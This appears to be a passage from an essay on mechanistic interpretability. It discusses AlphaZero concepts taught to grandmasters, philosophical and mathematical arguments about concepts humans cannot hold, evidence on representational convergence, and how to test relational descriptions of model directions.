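$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \geq v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

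Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, favors directions with few nonzero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so the calculation needs a further requirement to exclude it. This method does not require anyone to specify what the direction represents.

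Most directions found this way are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each direction, they collected positions in which it distinguished AlphaZero's plan from a worse one. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The direction counted as teachable if the weaker version improved. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, mostly because it required that the weaker version, before training, chose a different move from AlphaZero in at least 80% of the positions.

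To check for novelty, the researchers compared how well each direction could be rebuilt from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Passing this test is evidence that an idea is rare in human play, though grandmasters could know the idea and seldom use it.

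Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what a concept was or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

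| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it involved so few people and puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. The grandmasters may also have learned a more general lesson, to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out. They had controlled for something similar with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions for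 comparison.

One of the concepts shows how hard such an idea would be to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness that later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

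Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving the placement of pieces by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit this description may be incomplete. They also say it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. They suggest a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound familiar.

The gains suggest that people can learn at least part of a concept before anyone has named or described it. But a player might learn to find AlphaZero's moves without grouping positions the way AlphaZero does. The researchers could have tested this by asking the grandmasters to sort a mix of new positions from several concepts. A shared name would be useful only if different players sorted the positions in roughly the same way.

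The choice of pupils probably mattered too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a new word works best for a concept just beyond what the learner already knows, and the pupils were world champions, who are closer to AlphaZero's level than anyone else. Chess concepts are also easier to teach than most of what a language model represents, because AlphaZero's move gives the pupil a correct answer to every puzzle.

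If the four grandmasters had discussed the puzzles together, they might have named the bishop maneuver, much as earlier players named forks and pins. The name would have been useful to the four of them immediately, but other players would still have had to work through the positions.

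## Arguments about concepts that no human could hold

The grandmasters made some progress with AlphaZero's ideas, so those ideas weren't completely beyond them. A harder question is whether a model could use a concept that no human could ever grasp, however good the teaching. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks the broader question of whether there are truths that creatures like us could never think or say. If a neural network held such a concept, people could at least inspect the network.

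### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ for those a human interpreter understands. The interpreter doesn't yet have the concepts that are in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$, but may be able to learn them, as an English speaker can learn *goluboy* from paint samples. Alien concepts, $C_A$, are the ones that no explanation would get across:

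$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

They must also affect the model's computation, so an idle pattern in the activations doesn't count.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behavior, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The principle assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

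Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle. They say interpretability research depends on the weak form, and leave others to define the "explanatory complexity class" of suitable intelligences. Nobody can test the strong form until someone defines that class. The weak form needs a measure of "most", and they suggest options such as variance explained. But as with FVE, a tiny share of the variance can have a large effect on behavior.

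The conjecture rests on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any sufficiently general intelligence can understand any other. But simulating a system isn't the same as understanding it. A person could do Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic by hand, at one multiplication every ten seconds, and finish a single token in about 2,500 years without learning what any activation meant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves draw a similar distinction when they observe that a zip file compresses data but doesn't help anyone understand it.

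### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues use a similar division. $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, $H$ is the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and the rest is $X = M \setminus H$. They call the members of $X$ xeno-representations.

It isn't entirely clear how strange a concept has to be to count as a xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues introduce xeno-representations as concepts that people are incapable of having, but they also hope that people will eventually understand some of them. One of their hypothetical examples is a link between the spelling of distant words, which anyone could state in full. $X$ therefore seems to include unnamed concepts as well as untranslatable ones, while $C_A$ includes only untranslatable ones. AlphaZero's bishop maneuver could have belonged to $X$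 before the grandmasters studied it, but if they really learned it, it was never in $C_A$.

The main contribution of these arguments is to separate locating a representation from interpreting it, which interpretability researchers often treat as one achievement. Researchers have located a representation when they can find it repeatedly, measure it and change it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it makes. A set of coordinates, like the made-up name "glorp", is enough to locate a representation but not to interpret it.

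### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber descriptions. An activation with three entries, each either on or off, would have eight possible states. Each property, such as "the first entry is on", corresponds to a subset of those states, so there would be $2^8 = 256$ properties.

Now let the entries be real numbers, so that the set of states $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so someone could in principle list them all, shortest first, as $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and so on. Pick a different state $z_n$ to go with each description $d_n$. Then define a new property that includes $z_n$ exactly when the property described by $d_n$ leaves it out. The new property disagrees with every description on the list about at least one state, so none of them describes it. In symbols, with $\mathcal{D}$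 for the properties that have a finite description and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ for all properties,

$$|\mathcal{D}| \leq |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Logicians have shown that counting arguments of this type can fail. *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (2011) describes mathematical universes in which every real number has a definition, even though the theorem that real numbers are uncountable still holds there. The argument fails in these universes because they don't contain the table matching each definition to its number. The logician Myhill had already called the argument fallacious in 1952, in a passage that *Can each number be specified by a finite text?* (2019) quotes. Pierucci and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming such a table, a fixed function from descriptions to properties. That assumption is reasonable for one language and one space of activations,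 and according to *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, the argument does work for a fixed structure.

So the conclusion follows, but the properties it concerns may be uninteresting. One example is the family of properties "the activation along the refusal direction exceeds $t$", where $t$ can be any real number. There are uncountably many values of $t$ and only countably many descriptions, so almost all of these properties have no exact description. Yet anyone who understands refusal and thresholds understands them all, just as people understand room temperatures even though most of those have no exact description either.

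Language models store activations with finite precision, not as real numbers. If each of the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation takes up 16 bits, an activation has 65,536 bits and $N = 2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. There are then $2^N$ properties, and each has a finite description, such as a list of the states that have it, so the strict gap disappears. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and argue instead for a gap in complexity. Most properties have no description much shorter than $N$ bits, and $N$ is vastly greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

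But Llama can't use those properties either. Its weights, about 8 billion of them, take up roughly 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If a distinction between activations affects what Llama does next, its later layers must compute that distinction, so the weights and a short program that specifies where to look already describe it. That description is far too long for a person to read, but it is tiny compared with $N$ bits. No trained model could make a distinction that is too complex for any feasible description.

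The conclusion also doesn't match the subject of the paper. Pierucci and colleagues count mathematics and computer code as descriptions, so the coordinates of a direction count even if nobody knows what the direction means. $\mathcal{D}$ therefore contains everything researchers can locate. The argument separates $\mathcal{D}$ from the properties nobody can specify, but the interesting boundary is inside $\mathcal{D}$, between a paragraph that a person can use and a program that only a computer can run.

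Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to show that any model has crossed that boundary. They say most of the properties they count are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model represents. The counting argument gives almost no reason to expect a particular result from those experiments.

### Looking for a real example

They propose starting from the model's side, without a human concept in mind. Researchers would look for an internal structure that recurs across many contexts and then test whether it affects behavior. If $Z$ is the candidate's value and $Y$ is some measurable outcome, setting $Z$ to two different values, $a$ and $b$, should produce two different distributions of outcomes:

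$$P(Y \mid do(Z = a)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = b))$$

Here $do$ means the researchers set the value themselves. $Y$ could be as odd as the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". If the researchers search through enough candidates and outcomes, they will find some striking link by chance, so they would have to fix their measurements in advance and repeat the test on new data. They would also compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, since pushing hard in any direction can disrupt a model.

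Pierucci and colleagues also require a candidate to resist interpretation, meaning that its effects stay the same while the descriptions people or models give of it are poor or keep changing. This criterion is the weakest part of the programme, because a bad description is often the describer's fault. In the experiment that taught models a word for reckless sports advice, Gemma recognized the behavior reliably but defined the word as "understand", "lied" or "succeed". By this criterion, recklessness would have looked like a good candidate.

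Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People would probably call this "an expectation that gets revised", but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might be tracking something more precise. Researchers could test this by collecting revised expectations that don't activate the feature. If people then learned to predict those exceptions, they would be learning the concept. If they couldn't, and the feature still had consistent effects, it would be a serious candidate for a concept that no human could hold.

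### Language, and the limits of definition

People can combine words without limit, which is one reason to doubt that untranslatable concepts exist. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023) reports that the Swahili word *tumbo* covers both the belly and the womb. English has no such word, but the phrase "belly or womb" expresses the same meaning. Even Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, concede that a description may always be possible.

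A description can be possible in principle but too long to use, like the 16 gigabytes of Llama's weights. Descriptions also rely on concepts the reader already has, and extra length doesn't remove that limit. "Light blue" explains *goluboy* only to someone who already knows what blue is, and no description without color terms would teach blue to a person who had never seen it.

The philosopher Pruss (2025) distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A weak extension defines the new word in old words, as mathematicians define "continuous" using "limit". A strong extension needs something outside language, such as pointing at an example. Pruss also argues that people could name anything they can think by stipulating that some word means it. If so, a concept is untranslatable only if people can't think it, even after someone has shown them examples.

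Examples can convey more than definitions, as the chess study suggests, but they may not always be enough. If a feature depended on fifty weak cues at once, perhaps no one could remember them all. People could still apply it with a checklist, and explanatory optimism allows for such aids, but it isn't obvious that someone who needs the checklist every time has grasped the concept.

### What human text puts into a model

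Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and companies then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this training should produce a large overlap between a model's concepts and ours. The training is also the optimists' best reason to think that most of what a language model represents is familiar to us.

However, training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it predict the next token, even one the writers didn't know was there. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently learned such a pattern from the faulty data that caused its Russian replies. Hewitt and colleagues point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and nobody can yet explain why. The model is responding to a difference that people don't notice, though this could be an accident of its processing rather than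 a concept.

The overlap may also shrink as models learn more from other sources. AlphaZero, for example, learned from its own games. Pierucci and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that began with human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for success at a shared task. Such training encourages agents to develop distinctions that are useful to each other, but gives them no particular reason to keep those distinctions understandable to humans.

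### Whether separately trained models converge

If many different models arrived at the same concepts, they might be the concepts that the world itself suggests, and people might have arrived at them too. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main evidence came from comparing neighbors. Given $m$ images with captions, a researcher finds the $k$ images nearest to each image in a vision model $A$, and the $k$ captions nearest to each caption in a language model $B$. The score is the share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

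$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| N_A(i) \cap N_B(i) \right|$$

If a picture of a beagle has ten neighbors in each model and three of them match, that picture scores 0.3. The average score tends to rise as models get better.

Researchers still dispute how much this shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance alone. When they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the trend, because researchers usually take the best score over all pairs of layers, and the best of many scores has a higher chance level. They consider overall convergence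 an open question. Barez and colleagues find better support for shared algorithms than for shared representations.

Even complete convergence between models wouldn't show that people can understand what they converge on. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could both learn a distinction that no human makes. Convergence might even help researchers find unfamiliar concepts, since a structure that appears in several independently trained models is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Similarity to people would be more relevant, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) counts the human brain among the systems whose representations converge. But similarity scores are averages over many items. A model could group animals and vehicles much as people do and also use a few distinctions that people lack, and its score would hardly change.

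A mathematical result gives conditions under which translation is certain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. In their standard example, the parts are two separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, and Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is the temperature. It satisfies two conditions:

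$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

By the first condition, once someone knows the temperature, learning about one region tells them nothing more about the other. By the second, either region alone is enough to work out the temperature, with no uncertainty left. (In practice both hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for that.)

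Suppose Bob has a variable that also accounts for everything the two regions have in common. The regions share a temperature, so Bob's variable must contain it, and Alice's concept is a function of his variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob's variable could be the complete state of either region, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from either one.

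If a model plays Alice and a person plays Bob, a concept that meets these conditions can't be wholly alien, because the person's own picture of the world already contains the information. But many situations have no variable that meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an unfamiliar concept is most likely to matter where the model predicts better than people do, as AlphaZero does in chess. Nor does the theorem guarantee a helpful description, because a function can be too complicated for anyone to use.

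### Describing a concept by its relations

Suppose no phrase captures what some direction in Llama represents. A verbalizer could still report facts about it, for example that it is active on certain proofs, certain musical passages and some quarrels between friends, that it is close to the directions for irony and for loops in a program, and that strengthening it makes replies refer to themselves more often. Pierucci and colleagues say that someone could know all this and still be unable to say compactly what the direction represents.

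Whether the report names the concept depends on what we require of a name. If a name only has to identify the direction, a serial number is enough. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers a more useful standard. It defines a concept as a relation between a symbol and a set of examples, so "red" and the Latin "rubrum" are translations of each other because they apply to the same things. By that standard, the report succeeds if a reader can use it to identify the same new cases as the model does.

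*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why a list of triggers isn't enough to determine what an internal state represents. Suppose a state is active for dogs and sometimes, in poor light, for horses. It could represent dogs and be wrong about the horses, or it could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always be right. The triggers are the same in both cases. One influential answer is that the content depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. If the model goes on to predict barking, the state represents dogs, and its activation for a horse was an error.

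A report that covers effects as well as triggers therefore describes much more of the content than a list of triggers does. On this view of representation, it could describe nearly all of the content, and the reader would lack only the ability to think with the concept.

Readers could check such a report without already knowing what the direction means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether an activation represents a property: the activation carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model treat an input that lacks the property as one that has it. Readers can test the parts of a relational report in much the same way.

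| Part of the report | What readers predict | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the direction | Which new passages will activate it | Measure the activations |
| What it changes | How replies will differ when it is stronger or absent | Steer the model, and compare with random directions of the same length |
| What it resembles | Which other direction could replace it with little effect | Swap the two and compare the replies |

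The readers would have to do better than people who saw the same example passages but no report. They should also do better with the real report than with a copy that had one claim changed. To find out whether the verbalizer had any special access, researchers could ask another model to write a report from the example passages alone. If that report worked as well, reading the activation would have added nothing.

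Nobody has tested a verbalizer this way, and existing ones may not be good at it, since NLA descriptions rarely mention what causes a behavior. Researchers can also measure resemblances and effects without asking a model, so a verbalizer would save them work mainly by picking out the few relations that matter from the many thousands they could measure.

Readers who predict well may have learned the concept, or they may only be following instructions, like the person with the checklist. Testing them on new passages without the report would help to tell these apart. If they can still sort the passages, they have learned at least part of the concept and could name it. If they need the report every time, they have a reliable way of detecting something they don't understand. If no report or set of examples helps anyone, while steering along the direction keeps producing the same specific effects,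 the concept may be untranslatable, though it would always be possible that a better report would help.
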